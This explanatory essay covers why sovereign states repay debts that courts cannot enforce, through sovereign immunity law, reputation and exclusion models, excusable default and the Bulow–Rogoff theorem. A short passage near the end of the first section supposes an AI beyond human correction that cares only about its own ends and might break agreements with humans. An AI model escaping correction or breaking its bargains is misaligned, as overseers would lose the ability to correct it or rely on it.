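# Why states repay debts that no court can enforce, and whether an AI beyond correction would keep its agreements

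## Why is it a puzzle that states repay their debts?

Sovereign debt is money that a national government owes to its own citizens, foreign banks and bondholders, other governments, or lenders such as the World Bank. As with other debt, a contract sets out sums and dates and often names the courts that will hear a dispute. If a company stops paying, its creditors can go to court, and the court can take the company's buildings, machines and bank accounts and divide the proceeds. A government's creditors have no comparable remedy. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff observe in the World Economic Forum's *Why do countries repay their debts?* that sovereignty means outsiders cannot easily enter a country and seize what is there.

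In the nineteenth century, some creditor governments collected debts by invasion. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe noted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* in 1997 that this practice had ended and that few direct legal sanctions had replaced it. Since the early 1980s, economists have offered several explanations for why sovereign countries repay anyway, and they still disagree about them.

### What immunity still protects

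Sovereign immunity shields a state from the courts of other states. It is a rule of customary international law, which grows out of the settled practice of states. *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution* (Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund) names sovereign immunity and the lack of a central court for sovereign debt disputes as the two things that weaken a government's promise to pay. *Differing Perceptions?* (Weidemaier and Gulati) explains that under the older, absolute form of the rule, a national court could neither hear a suit against a foreign state nor enforce a judgment against it without that state's consent. During the twentieth century, this was replaced by a restrictive form, under which a state is presumed not to be immune when it engages in commerce.

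The United States and Britain both made the change by statute in the 1970s. The American law, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (*Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States*, 2011), keeps immunity as the default but removes it where the state has waived it, or where the claim rests on commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. A transaction's nature, not its purpose, decides whether it is commercial, so a bond issue can count as commercial even if the money pays for an army. In Britain, judges began applying the restrictive rule before Parliament legislated. A legal commentary on Mondaq picks out two cases reported in 1977. *The Philippine Admiral* applied the rule to state-owned trading ships, and in *Trendtex* the Court of Appeal reasoned that political motives do not give a commercial act immunity. The *State Immunity Act 1978* then enacted the rule, and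 its definition of a commercial transaction expressly includes "any loan".

So a bondholder can usually sue, but both statutes make it much harder to collect. In the United States, a creditor who has won a judgment against a foreign state can generally seize only property that the state uses for commercial activity there, and only if a further condition holds, such as a waiver or a connection between the property and the claim. The court must allow a reasonable time after the judgment before it orders a seizure, and a government could use that time to move money out of a New York account. A creditor who wants to act sooner needs an explicit waiver. Creditors cannot seize military property. They also cannot seize funds that a foreign central bank holds for its own account, unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived that protection. According to a New York Fed account of the law,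 Congress protected these funds because it wanted foreign central banks to keep their dollar reserves in the United States.

Collecting from a state is no easier under British law. As enacted, the *State Immunity Act 1978* bars seizure of a state's property unless the state consents in writing or the property is in commercial use. A clause accepting the jurisdiction of the English courts does not count as consent to seizure. If the head of the state's diplomatic mission certifies that an asset is not in commercial use, the court accepts the certificate unless the creditor proves otherwise. Central-bank property never counts as commercial for this purpose.

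Creditors can seize little of a government's property. Most of it lies within the government's own borders, and Brookings' *Revisiting Sovereign Bankruptcy* (2016) says that courts there are reluctant to side with creditors against their own government. Much of the property abroad consists of embassies, central-bank funds and military installations, which have special protection. Creditors might be able to seize a state airline's aircraft at a foreign airport, but many governments have sold their airlines.

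Lenders can seldom solve this problem by demanding collateral, as a mortgage bank does. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) explain why in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*. If the collateral stays in the borrowing country, the lender cannot seize it. If it moves abroad, the borrower usually loses the use of it, and a country that places 100 million dollars abroad to borrow 100 million has gained nothing.

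Courts still matter to sovereign debt. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, built a dataset covering four decades and found that creditor lawsuits have become increasingly common and have raised the cost of default. The suits against Argentina are the famous example. The law that governs a bond also matters. Bulow and Rogoff recall that when the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank and the European Commission decided to force losses on Greece's private creditors, they imposed a write-down of 53.5% on debt under Greek law but could not force a significant one on debt under British law. "No court can enforce" therefore means that a court cannot take enough of a state's property to settle the debt, as it does with a bankrupt firm. It can still give judgment against the state and make its dealings abroad awkward.

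### Unable to pay, or unwilling

A default is a full or partial failure to pay a debt on the agreed terms. Lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly, as do Eaton and colleagues. In this narrower sense, a default occurs only when the lender formally declares that the borrower has broken a condition of the loan, which a lender may prefer not to do. Repudiation goes further than default in the ordinary sense, because the debtor refuses to recognise a debt that it could pay.

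States rarely refuse outright and permanently to repay. Bulow and Rogoff write that default is partial in virtually every real case, even if the money arrives years late. Defaults usually end in a restructuring, an agreement that replaces a debt with a smaller or later claim. Creditors measure their loss by the haircut, the share of the claim's present value that disappears. Present value is what a future payment is worth today, so delay alone can produce a large haircut. Suppose a government owes 100 now and persuades its creditors to wait ten years without interest. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 100 in ten years is worth about 61 today, so the haircut is about 39%, even though the sum written on the bond has not changed.

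Firms often default because they are insolvent, meaning that their debts exceed their assets. Eaton and colleagues argue that insolvency hardly applies to countries, because a country's debt is almost always smaller than the value of what its government and nationals own. The government could in principle raise the money through taxes or asset sales. The limits on how much it can take from its citizens are usually trade-offs, such as between paying foreigners and keeping hospitals open, or between paying and staying in office.

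They also object to the word "illiquid", which describes a borrower that has the wealth to repay but cannot turn it into cash in time. If everyone expected such a borrower to pay in the end, some lender would lend it the cash it needs now. When no lender does, the likely explanation is that lenders doubt the borrower will be willing to repay later.

This seems generally right, though the line between being unable and being unwilling to pay is blurrier in practice. A government that would have to let its people go hungry to pay is "unwilling" only in the economist's sense. Lenders appear to recognise this. Eaton and colleagues describe Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck's idea of "excusable default", in which both sides understand from the outset that the debtor will pay less in bad circumstances, and lenders punish it only for paying less than the circumstances justify. This requires lenders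 to be able to see the debtor's circumstances.

### How much states owe, and how often they fail to pay

The sums at stake are very large. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026) puts global public debt at just under 94% of world output in 2025 and projects that it will reach 100% by 2029. The IMF's debt database puts the dollar total at US$99.2 trillion, according to Profit's *Global debt edges up to $251 trillion, nears 235% of GDP*.

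But by a preliminary count, about US$425 billion of government debt, or 0.4% of the total, was in default in 2024. Advanced economies had none. Four states (Venezuela, Russia, Iraq and Lebanon) accounted for 55% of the amount.

The 0.4% figure makes the repayment record look somewhat better than it is. Rich countries owe most of the world's public debt, and nobody is much surprised that they pay. Picci, Harcourt and Hertling (2025) put the outstanding debt of low- and middle-income countries at US$3.56 trillion, and the debt in default is about 12% of that. This is a rough comparison, because the two amounts do not cover quite the same countries or kinds of debt. The count of debt in default also excludes restructured debt and the losses that creditors took on it. Default looks almost ordinary if one counts governments instead of dollars, since 86 governments had some debt in default in 2024,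 many of them for small amounts.

Even so, states usually repay, and repayment is expensive. Low- and middle-income countries spent US$471.52 billion on servicing their debts in 2024, according to Picci and colleagues, more than the entire stock of debt in default worldwide. For some of the poorest countries, debt service takes as much as 38% of export earnings. These governments have urgent uses for the money at home, and their creditors could seize very little.

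### When does keeping an agreement pay?

Part of the answer must lie in what borrowing does for a country. One benefit is consumption smoothing, which means borrowing or drawing on savings in bad years and repaying or saving in good ones, so that spending varies less than income. Suppose a country that lives off one crop earns 80 in a bad year and 120 in the next. If it borrows 20 in the bad year and repays it in the good one, it can spend about 100 in both, leaving interest aside. People generally prefer this, because losing 20 in a bad year hurts them more than gaining 20 in a good year helps. But by the good year the country has already had the benefit of the loan and only has to repay it, which raises the question of what stops it from keeping the 20.

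Eaton and colleagues reduce the problem to two periods. A government borrows an amount L and owes (1 + i)L a period later, where i is the interest that lenders could earn elsewhere. If it fails to pay, it suffers a penalty that it would give up P to avoid. It pays when the debt is no larger than the penalty, that is, when (1 + i)L ≤ P. Lenders can work this out too, so they lend no more than

L ≤ P / (1 + i).

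With a penalty worth 110 and interest at 10%, lenders will lend the government at most 100. It does not default, so it never suffers the penalty. If it wants to borrow more than 100, it would be better off with a heavier penalty for default, because lenders would then trust it with more. This helps explain why governments routinely waive their immunity in bond contracts. Bulow and Rogoff similarly suggest that Greece might have lost its place in the European Union by defaulting, and that this risk arguably helped persuade creditors to lend it so much.

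If P is zero, L is zero as well. Without any penalty, there would be no sovereign loans and therefore no defaults. Lenders have lent states trillions of dollars, which is evidence that they believe in some penalty, and the dispute is over what that penalty is.

States sometimes default. Eaton and colleagues account for this by letting the penalty for default vary with events, so that the government repays in some circumstances and not in others. Lenders then charge for the risk. A lender who would accept 5% interest on a safe loan must charge nearly 17% if it expects full repayment nine times in ten and nothing otherwise.

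Most real penalties arrive over years, so two periods are too few to represent them. Adding up penalties at different dates requires a discount factor, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an actor gives to a benefit or loss one period later. With a discount factor of 0.95, 100 next year is worth 95 today, and 100 the year after is worth about 90. A more patient actor has a higher discount factor, and a government that expects to lose the next election may have a low one.

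The general test can now be put in words: an actor keeps an agreement if the gain from breaking it now is no larger than the discounted value of what the breach would cost later. Write G for the gain, δ for the discount factor, and C₁, C₂ and so on for the costs one period later, two periods later and onwards. The condition is

G ≤ δC₁ + δ²C₂ + δ³C₃ + …

If the cost is the same amount C in every later period, the right-hand side adds up to δC / (1 − δ). Suppose a government could keep 100 by defaulting but would lose 8 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the losses add up to 152 and it repays, but with a discount factor of 0.90 they add up to 72 and it defaults. Only its patience differs between the two cases, and the choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.93. Only costs that the borrower expects count, so a threat it does not believe adds nothing to the right-hand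 side, however severe the threatened punishment.

An agreement that passes this test for everyone involved is self-enforcing. Each party keeps it without an outside enforcer because they do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

Economists explain sovereign repayment by three kinds of cost that a default can bring. The first is the loss of future credit, since nobody may lend to the defaulter again. The second is the harm that creditors or their governments can do beyond refusing new loans, through sanctions and lost trade. The third is damage to the defaulting country's own economy. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) surveyed the research in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* and found limited support for explanations based on external sanctions or exclusion from the capital market, and more support for those that stress domestic costs. The three explanations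 are compatible, because their costs can be added together, but economists dispute which costs are large enough to matter.

The same inequality interests people who worry about an AI beyond correction, meaning one that humans can no longer shut down, retrain or punish against its will. If such an AI cared only about its own ends, any bargain between it and humans would have to be self-enforcing, as a sovereign loan largely is. This is an analogy, and even if states face costs when they default, an AI that broke its agreements might not face similar ones.

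## Can the fear of losing future credit make a state repay?

The loss of future credit can only deter a state that expects to want credit again. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) built what became the standard model of sovereign lending on this point in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*. They begin with a country that plans to borrow for some years and then never again. While its new loans exceed its repayments, it gains by staying on good terms with lenders. Once its repayments exceed its new loans, it no longer gains from access to credit and will repudiate its debts. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to it at all.

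This reasoning rules out some loans that look sound. A poor country may gain a great deal by borrowing to build roads and factories. But as Eaton and colleagues pointed out in their 1986 survey, such borrowing stops once further investment at home earns no more than the interest rate. From then on the country only pays, so it loses nothing from exclusion (the refusal of lenders to lend again). A fast-growing country poses a similar problem, because it wants to borrow against its future income but may not need to borrow again once it is rich.

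The threat of exclusion also works only if lending has no known end date. If everyone knew the last year in which a loan could fall due, the state would have no future credit to lose in that year and would not repay, so nobody would make that loan. Exclusion would then be no threat in the year before, and so on back to the first loan. Crawford (1987) notes in *International Lending, Long-Term Credit Relationships, and Dynamic Contract Theory* that the relationship need not last forever, as long as there is always a reasonable chance of it continuing for another period.

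### Good years, bad years and the debt ceiling

Eaton and Gersovitz consider a country whose income alternates forever between high and low. It borrows in a bad year and owes the loan, with interest, in the next good year. If it does not repay, no one ever lends to it again, so its consumption rises and falls with its income.

Write y_H for income in a good year, y_L for income in a bad year, b for the loan and i for the interest rate. Utility, u(c), is the economist's measure of how well off the country is when it consumes c, and δ is the discount factor, as before. The state makes its choice in a good year, when repayment is due. If it repays now and in every later good year, its value is

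V(repay) = u(y_H − (1 + i)b) + δu(y_L + b) + δ²u(y_H − (1 + i)b) + …

If it defaults, it keeps the money this year and lives on its own income from then on:

V(default) = u(y_H) + δu(y_L) + δ²u(y_H) + …

Both sums repeat the same pattern every two years, so it is enough to compare one good year and the bad year after it. The state repays if

u(y_H) − u(y_H − (1 + i)b) ≤ δ[u(y_L + b) − u(y_L)].

The left-hand side is the gain from keeping the money in a good year, and the right-hand side is the discounted loss from having no loan in the next bad year. This is the general test for keeping an agreement, except that the loss from a breach now comes from the country's own circumstances.

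As the loan grows, the gain from default eventually exceeds the loss. Each additional unit the state gives up in a good year hurts more than the last, while each additional unit it borrows in a bad year helps less. The debt ceiling is the loan at which the gain equals the loss, so the state is indifferent between repaying and defaulting. As in the two-period model, lenders who know the country's circumstances lend only up to the ceiling, so default never happens.

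Banks did cap their lending to individual states. Eaton and Gersovitz report that these "country limits" were common and that the American bank Morgan Guaranty had introduced them in the late 1960s. This supports the idea that lenders ration credit to states, though it does not show that they based the limits on how much a state would lose if it could no longer borrow.

### A worked example

Suppose that income alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 and that the interest rate is 5%. Let utility be the natural logarithm of consumption, written ln, which means that a given percentage cut hurts equally at any level of consumption. The state borrows 0.20 in each bad year and repays 0.21 in the next good year, so it consumes 1.00 in bad years and 0.99 in good ones. If lenders exclude it and it has no savings, it consumes 0.8 and 1.2. It repays if

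ln 0.99 + δ ln 1.00 ≥ ln 1.2 + δ ln 0.8.

The ln 1.00 term is zero, so the left-hand side is about −0.010 and the right-hand side is about 0.182 − 0.223δ. The state therefore repays if its discount factor is at least about 0.862. For a state with exactly that discount factor, 0.20 is the ceiling.

This does not require much patience, but politics could still push a government below the threshold. Suppose ministers have a discount factor of 0.95, expect a one-in-five chance of losing office each year, and care nothing about what happens after they leave. They then weight next year at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below the threshold, so they default.

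The table gives the ceiling for other cases, still with logarithmic utility and 5% interest. Each figure is the largest loan the state could take in every bad year and still choose to repay.

| Discount factor | Income of 1.1 and 0.9 | Income of 1.2 and 0.8 | Income of 1.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

A more patient state can borrow more, because the losses from exclusion lie in the future. With income of 1.2 and 0.8, a state whose discount factor is 0.70 or less cannot borrow at all. A state with more volatile income can also borrow much more, although bankers usually think of an unstable borrower as a bad risk. A country with a steady income loses little when lenders shut it out, so the threat of exclusion can secure only a small loan.

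Eaton and Gersovitz point out that a state may borrow less than the ceiling, because its actual debt is the smaller of what it wants and what lenders allow. With income of 1.2 and 0.8, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 could borrow 0.29 but wants only about 0.20. At a discount factor of 0.80, it wants about 0.28 but can get only 0.13. Their extreme case is a country that faces mass starvation in its worst years. Lenders could safely lend it almost any amount, but if interest rates were high, it might borrow only enough to keep its people alive.

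Risk aversion matters because it determines how much uneven consumption hurts a state. If a state does not mind ups and downs, its utility equals its consumption. Defaulting on the loan of 0.20 gains it 0.21 now and loses it 0.20 a year later, so it would default at any discount factor below 1. A state with utility of −1/c, which by the usual measure is twice as risk-averse as one with logarithmic utility, repays the same loan if its discount factor is at least about 0.71.

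Eaton and colleagues add that losing access to credit hurts a state more when credit is cheap. In the example, raising the interest rate from 5% to 10% raises the discount factor required for repayment from 0.862 to about 0.91.

### Why other lenders would also refuse

Exclusion works only if lenders refuse to lend to a state that has defaulted. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, they lose nothing by refusing, because competition has already driven their profit on each loan to zero. New lenders also refuse, because a state that has lost its access to credit has no reputation left to protect and would default on them too. If everyone expects that default, refusing is rational for each lender.

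Crawford calls this an external implicit contract, an unwritten agreement that holds partly because outsiders would punish a breach. In an internal one, a party that cheats loses only its current partner. An external contract can support larger promises because a cheater has more to lose, but outsiders must be able to see who has cheated. They also need to know how much the state already owes, since a lender who sees only its own loan cannot tell whether the state has passed its ceiling.

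Charging a defaulter a higher interest rate would not be an effective substitute for refusing to lend to it. Eaton and Gersovitz argue that a state that does not intend to repay will not care about the rate, so a higher one only increases the debt on which it defaults.

### When bad years come without warning

In practice, a state cannot foresee its income. It may borrow in one bad year and have to repay in another, when it can least spare the money, so default becomes possible. Volatility raises the ceiling by making exclusion more painful, but lowers it by making a long run of bad years more likely. Eaton and Gersovitz conclude that the overall effect is ambiguous, so the steep rise across the table holds only when everyone can foresee income.

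Lenders can respond by keeping loans so small that the state would repay after any run of bad years, though this may mean lending very little. They can require payment by a fixed date, as bondholders do, and charge interest for the risk. Or they can postpone payment until the state's income recovers, but then they must tell bad luck from bad management, because a state that could always delay without a penalty would have no reason to pay.

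Bad luck can also strike many borrowers at once. The Great Depression showed that an economic slump could cause widespread default. By the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers were in default on the interest on 77% of the dollar loans Americans had made to them. Some later resumed payments, so not all of these defaults were outright repudiations. Eaton and Gersovitz recall that before 1929, two students of foreign lending could still argue that wars and revolutions caused most defaults and that economic slumps rarely did.

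Permanent exclusion looks like a crude response to defaults of this kind. Crawford makes a related criticism, that any rule under which a single breach ends cooperation forever leaves no room for mistakes. He also notes that milder punishment has an advantage when punishing hurts the punisher too.

### Defaults that lenders excuse

In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck (1985) tried to explain three patterns they saw in the history of sovereign debt: states default in identifiably bad times, they usually default on only part of what they owe, and they can often borrow again soon afterwards. A model in which any default leads to permanent exclusion from credit fits none of these patterns well.

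Their answer is the idea of excusable default, which makes a sovereign loan partly insurance. They call the loan a contingent claim, a right to a payment whose size depends on events, even if the bond promises a fixed sum. They say a state would insure itself by borrowing because contracts with many small insurers would be costly to write and enforce, and the state would have to make the insurers pay after a disaster. If it borrows, it holds the largest payout it might need in advance and returns what it doesn't need.

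Suppose that a state's income is 110 in a good year, 80 in a poor year and 40 in a disastrous one, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Average income is 100. Leaving interest aside, the state borrows 60 and keeps the money in safe assets until it knows its income. In a good year it pays the lenders 70, in a poor year 40, and in a disastrous year nothing. It then has 100 left to consume in every case, and the lenders get back 60 on average. The extra 10 that it pays in good years works like an insurance premium. In general, with full insurance, the payment is

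R(z) = (1 + i)b + z − z̄,

where z is this year's income and z̄ is average income. Eaton and colleagues observe that the written contract has to state the largest of these payments, here 70, because lenders cannot normally raise the sum later. By the letter of the contract, then, the state defaults on 30 in a poor year and on all 70 in a disastrous one. Lenders excuse both defaults and go on lending.

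Lenders in Grossman and Van Huyck's model do not excuse repudiation. If the state ever pays less than its circumstances called for, they expect nothing from it in future and stop lending. An arrangement can therefore last only if, at every level of income, the state does at least as well by making the expected payment as by paying nothing and living without loans.

The state is most tempted to repudiate in good years, because it owes the most then. With logarithmic utility and no savings after repudiation, the state in this example repays in a good year only if its discount factor is at least about 0.93. In a poor year 0.90 is enough, and in a disastrous year it owes nothing. People usually picture the temptation as greatest when money is short, which is true of a loan with a fixed payment but not when lenders excuse the state in bad years.

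If the state is not patient enough, lenders reduce what they ask for in good years. Since they receive less on average, they lend less, and the state has to bear more of its own risk or invest less. Grossman and Van Huyck find that this kind of ceiling is more likely to bind when a state discounts the future heavily, is not very averse to risk, or earns little by investing what it borrows. They assume that a state that repudiates its debt loses its reputation for good, but note that letting its reputation recover would have the same effect as making the state less patient. So if lenders forgive repudiation quickly in practice, they cannot safely lend as much.

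Later evidence supports the claim that defaults are partial better than the claim that they happen in bad times. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt: A Review*, cite studies that put investors' average losses at roughly 30% to 40%, though the losses varied widely between cases. Arellano, Mateos-Planas and Ríos-Rull add that governments in emerging markets keep borrowing and paying some of their debts during a partial default.

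The link between default and bad times is looser. Aguiar and Amador summarise work by Tomz and Wright, who found that output was on average only 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began. More than a third of the 169 defaults they studied began when output was at or above trend, and countries often fell below trend without defaulting. Lenders may have had grounds for leniency other than low output, such as a banking crisis, but many of these defaults had no obvious excuse.

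Creditors may find it hard to recognise genuine bad times. Aguiar and Amador note that very few sovereign bonds tie payments to the state of the economy. Possible reasons are that a government could manipulate the economic figures and that creditors may be unable to check them. Still, renegotiation after a default can make repayment of a debt with fixed terms depend on events, as Grossman and Van Huyck supposed.

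### No other way to smooth consumption

In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), Bulow and Rogoff group the two models as the reputational approach, in which a state repays because a good reputation improves its ability to borrow later. This works only if the state is worse off without loans. In the first example, the excluded state has to consume 0.8 in every bad year because it has no other way to smooth its consumption.

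Eaton and Gersovitz knew this was a strong assumption. They mentioned that a country could hold reserves, invest abroad, or build irrigation dams against crop failure. They thought creditors might confiscate a defaulter's assets abroad, which could leave it with stores such as gold that earn no interest. They judged that exclusion was "probably" still a penalty. Crawford objected that they had arbitrarily ruled out saving in the version with uncertain income. Grossman and Van Huyck argued that a state's savings are limited and could not completely smooth its consumption.

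But in the first example, being able to store gold is enough to make default the better choice, however patient the state is. A state that defaults in a good year has 1.2 to spend. If it puts 0.20 into gold and sells it in the next bad year, it can consume 1.00 every year from then on, whereas repaying would have left it with 0.99 in good years. Saving abroad at interest would make default even more attractive.

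## Why did Bulow and Rogoff conclude that reputation alone cannot support lending?

A state that can save has less reason to borrow. Bulow and Rogoff (1988) built a proof on this observation in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, and the *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 1989. They concluded that if a state that defaults loses only the chance to borrow again, it will eventually be better off defaulting, so lenders who foresee this will not lend.

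The state whose income alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 owes 0.21 in a good year. Suppose it keeps this money and deposits 0.1905 of it in a foreign bank at 5% interest. In the next bad year the deposit is worth 0.20, the amount the state would otherwise have borrowed. It then makes the same deposit out of its income in every later good year.

The state then consumes 1.0095 in good years and 1.00 in bad ones forever. If it had repaid, it would have consumed 0.99 and 1.00. Defaulting leaves it better off every other year and never worse off, so default beats repayment whatever the state's discount factor or attitude to risk. The gain of about 0.0195 in each good year is the 0.01 in interest the state no longer pays on each loan plus the 0.0095 it earns on each deposit.

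A state gains from default however small the loan. If it owes 1.05b on a loan of b, it needs to deposit only b/1.05 to replace the next loan. With a discount factor of 0.95, this state could safely borrow 0.29 if it had no way to save, but its debt ceiling falls to zero once it can save abroad.

The same reasoning covers loans for investment. Cole and Kehoe, in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, imagine a government with no money of its own and a project that needs one unit of investment every other year. If the project returns 1.3 a year later and interest is again 5%, a government that borrows each time repays 1.05 and consumes 0.25. If it defaults when the first loan falls due, it can deposit about 0.95 with what Cole and Kehoe call "Swiss bankers", who keep their promises to everyone, and consume about 0.35. A year later the deposit has grown to one unit, which pays for the next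 project, so the government never needs to borrow again.

### Reputation contracts and cash-in-advance contracts

Bulow and Rogoff distinguish two ways a state can deal with foreign investors. One is a reputation contract, a loan secured only by the debtor's wish to keep its reputation as a good borrower. If the state defaults, creditors cannot obstruct its trade or seize its foreign assets. The worst they can do is refuse ever to sign another reputation contract with it.

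A cash-in-advance contract is a deposit or insurance policy that the country pays for first and that never requires a later payment from it. The state pays an amount A in one period and receives a payout X in the next, and the payout may depend on events. A foreign investor will accept the contract if it meets two conditions:

E_t[X_{t+1}] = (1 + i)A_t, and X_{t+1} ≥ 0 whatever happens.

E_t is the average over all possible outcomes, given what everyone knows in period t. The equation gives the investor the market rate of return on average, and the inequality means the investor never has to collect anything from the state. An insurer that already has its premium has no reason to care whether the customer pays other debts. Bank deposits, treasury bills and shares all work this way, and a state can also stockpile gold or foreign currency.

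Cash-in-advance contracts can replace both the credit and the insurance in a sovereign loan. In the earlier example, the state's income is 110, 80 or 40, and its lenders excuse it in bad years. In a good year it has 170, which is its income of 110 plus the 60 it borrowed, and it owes 70.

Suppose it repudiates the debt and spends 10 on an insurance policy instead. The policy pays nothing if next year is good, 30 if it is poor and 70 if it is disastrous. Each bad outcome has a probability of 10%, so the average payout is 10 and the insurer breaks even, leaving interest aside. If the state renews the policy every year, it can consume 100 a year, as it did when it borrowed, and still have 60 left over from the default. This works only if insurers pay after a disaster, and Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the insurers' own countries would make them.

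### The proof

These examples have a simple pattern of income and loans, but the theorem covers any pattern, including unpredictable income, and it does not depend on how lenders decide whom to punish or for how long. The argument starts from the moment when the debt is largest relative to what the state can ever earn. From then on, the state can expect to pay out more than it receives, so it would do better to put those payments into assets of its own.

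Write y_t for the country's net income in period t, meaning its output less what it invests. W_t is the market value of all its income from then on, which is what investors would pay for a claim to the whole of it:

W_t = E_t[y_t + y_{t+1}/(1 + i) + y_{t+2}/(1 + i)² + …]

Let R_t be the payment that the reputation contract requires in period t. It is negative when lenders are due to give the state money. The value of the state's reputation debt is

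D_t = E_t[R_t + R_{t+1}/(1 + i) + R_{t+2}/(1 + i)² + …]

In the example with incomes of 1.2 and 0.8, W is about 21.10 in good years and 20.90 in bad ones. D is 0.21 in good years. It is zero in bad years, because the new loan of 0.20 is worth the same as the repayment of 0.21 a year later.

**Debt is at most some share of income.** Nobody can collect more from a state than it earns, so D can never exceed W. Let k be the smallest share, between 0 and 1, such that

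D_t ≤ kW_t

in every period and whatever happens. In the example, k is 0.21/21.10, or just under 1%. The aim is to show that k must be zero.

**Near the limit, default pays.** Suppose k is above zero. At some point the debt must come close to kW, since otherwise a smaller share would have served as the limit. So there is a period s in which the debt is at least the share k of the value of income from the next period on:

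D_s ≥ k(W_s − y_s).

This step can fail in unusual cases, for example if a run of bad shocks could shrink income towards zero, but economists have since found a proof that covers these cases.

In period s, the state stops paying its lenders and starts to buy cash-in-advance contracts. It pays

A_s = R_s − [D_s − k(W_s − y_s)]

in that period. In every later period t, it receives the payout from its last contract and buys a new one:

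X_t = kW_t − D_t

A_t = X_t + R_t − ky_t.

**The replacement costs less than repayment.** In period s, the term in square brackets is zero or more, so the state pays no more for its first contract than it would have paid its lenders. In each later period, the state pays A_t − X_t after subtracting the payout. This equals R_t − ky_t, which is less than the loan payment R_t by a share k of the year's income. The state can consume or invest that saving on top of the money it would have had if it had kept the loan.

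**Foreign investors will accept the contracts.** The payouts kW_t − D_t are never negative, because debt never exceeds kW_t. Investors also earn the market return. To see this, note how the two values change from one period to the next:

E_t[W_{t+1}] = (1 + i)(W_t − y_t)

E_t[D_{t+1}] = (1 + i)(D_t − R_t).

Each value loses the part that falls in the current period, and the rest grows at the interest rate. The average payout next period is therefore (1 + i)[k(W_t − y_t) − (D_t − R_t)], which equals (1 + i)A_t.

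So if k is above zero, at some point the state can default, consume at least as much in that period, and consume more in every later one. It would default then, so lenders would not have agreed to the contract. Hence k is zero, which gives Theorem 1, that D_t ≤ 0 in every period, meaning the state can save but can never be a net debtor on reputation alone.

In the two-income example, these formulas give a deposit of about 0.198 in each good year and a payout of 0.208 in each bad year. The state consumes about 1.002 in good years and 1.008 in bad ones. It is better off than under the loan by nearly 1% of its income every year, whereas the simple deposit of 0.1905 gave it the whole gain in good years.

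A defaulter with no savings can still afford insurance for ever. It buys the first contract with the instalment that it withheld from its lenders. *Deuda soberana* (1988), the Spanish translation of the published article, makes clear that this instalment may be enough even if it is very small compared with the whole debt.

### What direct sanctions add

Bulow and Rogoff then suppose that creditors have some direct sanction, such as a legal power to obstruct the defaulter's trade. Let the sanction cost the state π_t in each period in which it stands in default, always less than its income, and let Π_t be the present value of these costs from period t on. Theorem 2 is

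D_t ≤ Π_t.

The proof is the same as before, except that the sanctions are first taken out by subtracting Π from the debt and from the value of income, and π from each payment and each period's income. By the same argument, D − Π, the part of the debt that sanctions do not secure, cannot be above zero.

For example, sanctions that cost a state 0.01 in every year of default have a present value of 0.21 at 5% interest, so they could support a debt of at most 0.21. This happens to be what the two-income state owes in a good year. Doubling the sanctions would double the limit, but a state with a perfect record of repayment faces the same limit as one with no record. Even this limit may be too high, because creditors gain nothing directly from imposing sanctions and the debtor can bargain with them, as in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*.

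This argument is consistent with the fact that states repay and benefit from foreign credit, and that lenders may refuse a defaulter. Bulow and Rogoff think that defaulters do have less access to capital markets, but they attribute this to creditors' legal rights. In their World Economic Forum column, they give the example of Argentina defaulting on a loan from Citibank and then borrowing from Bank of America. Bank of America would risk Citibank claiming the repayments, so Argentina would have reason to settle with Citibank first. Creditors who can seize assets abroad can also seize the deposits on which the defaulter in the theorem relies. In that case, the state repays because it fears seizure.

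The reason countries repay matters because debtors can bargain over legal claims but not over what the market believes. It also affects the advice an indebted country should get. In 1987 John Reed, the chairman of Citicorp, argued that debtor countries should pay more in their own interest, because they could then borrow more freely. Bulow and Rogoff answered that a country that can persuade its creditors to forgive part of its debt should do so. They argued that it has no reputation for repayment to damage, so forgiven debts "will be forgotten", as the paper's title implies.

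They also point to facts that are hard to reconcile with reputation models. If reputation were all that secured a loan, lenders should be as willing to have disputes heard in the debtor's courts as anywhere else, yet sovereign bonds usually name courts in New York or London. And a state that borrows to smooth its consumption should borrow in bad times and repay in good ones. But the World Economic Forum column notes that Mexico's foreign debt grew by more than 1,000% in the 1970s and early 1980s, during an unprecedented oil boom. A surge in good investment projects could in theory explain this, but Bulow and Rogoff doubt it because of how Mexico's governments spent money in those years.

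This evidence is good reason to think that law matters to lenders, but weaker support for the claim that reputation adds nothing, since lenders could care about both.

### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes nothing about the state's preferences except that it prefers more consumption to less, and it does not require lenders to know those preferences exactly. Its stronger assumptions are about the markets in which the state can borrow and save.

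The country must be small enough that its borrowing and saving do not move the world interest rate. Bulow and Rogoff thought this was a reasonable assumption for the debtors of the 1980s. In 1986 the combined output of Mexico, Argentina, Venezuela, Colombia and Chile was about the same as that of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Fifteen heavily indebted countries together produced less than the Tokyo region.

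The argument depends on foreign investors competing for the country's business. If only one bank could provide the insurance that a state needs, losing that bank's goodwill would hurt the state. With competition, a new investor can offer whatever the old lender did. Moving to new institutions may cost something, and Bulow and Rogoff accept that reputation could support a debt up to that amount. They expect the amount to be small compared with what most poor countries owe.

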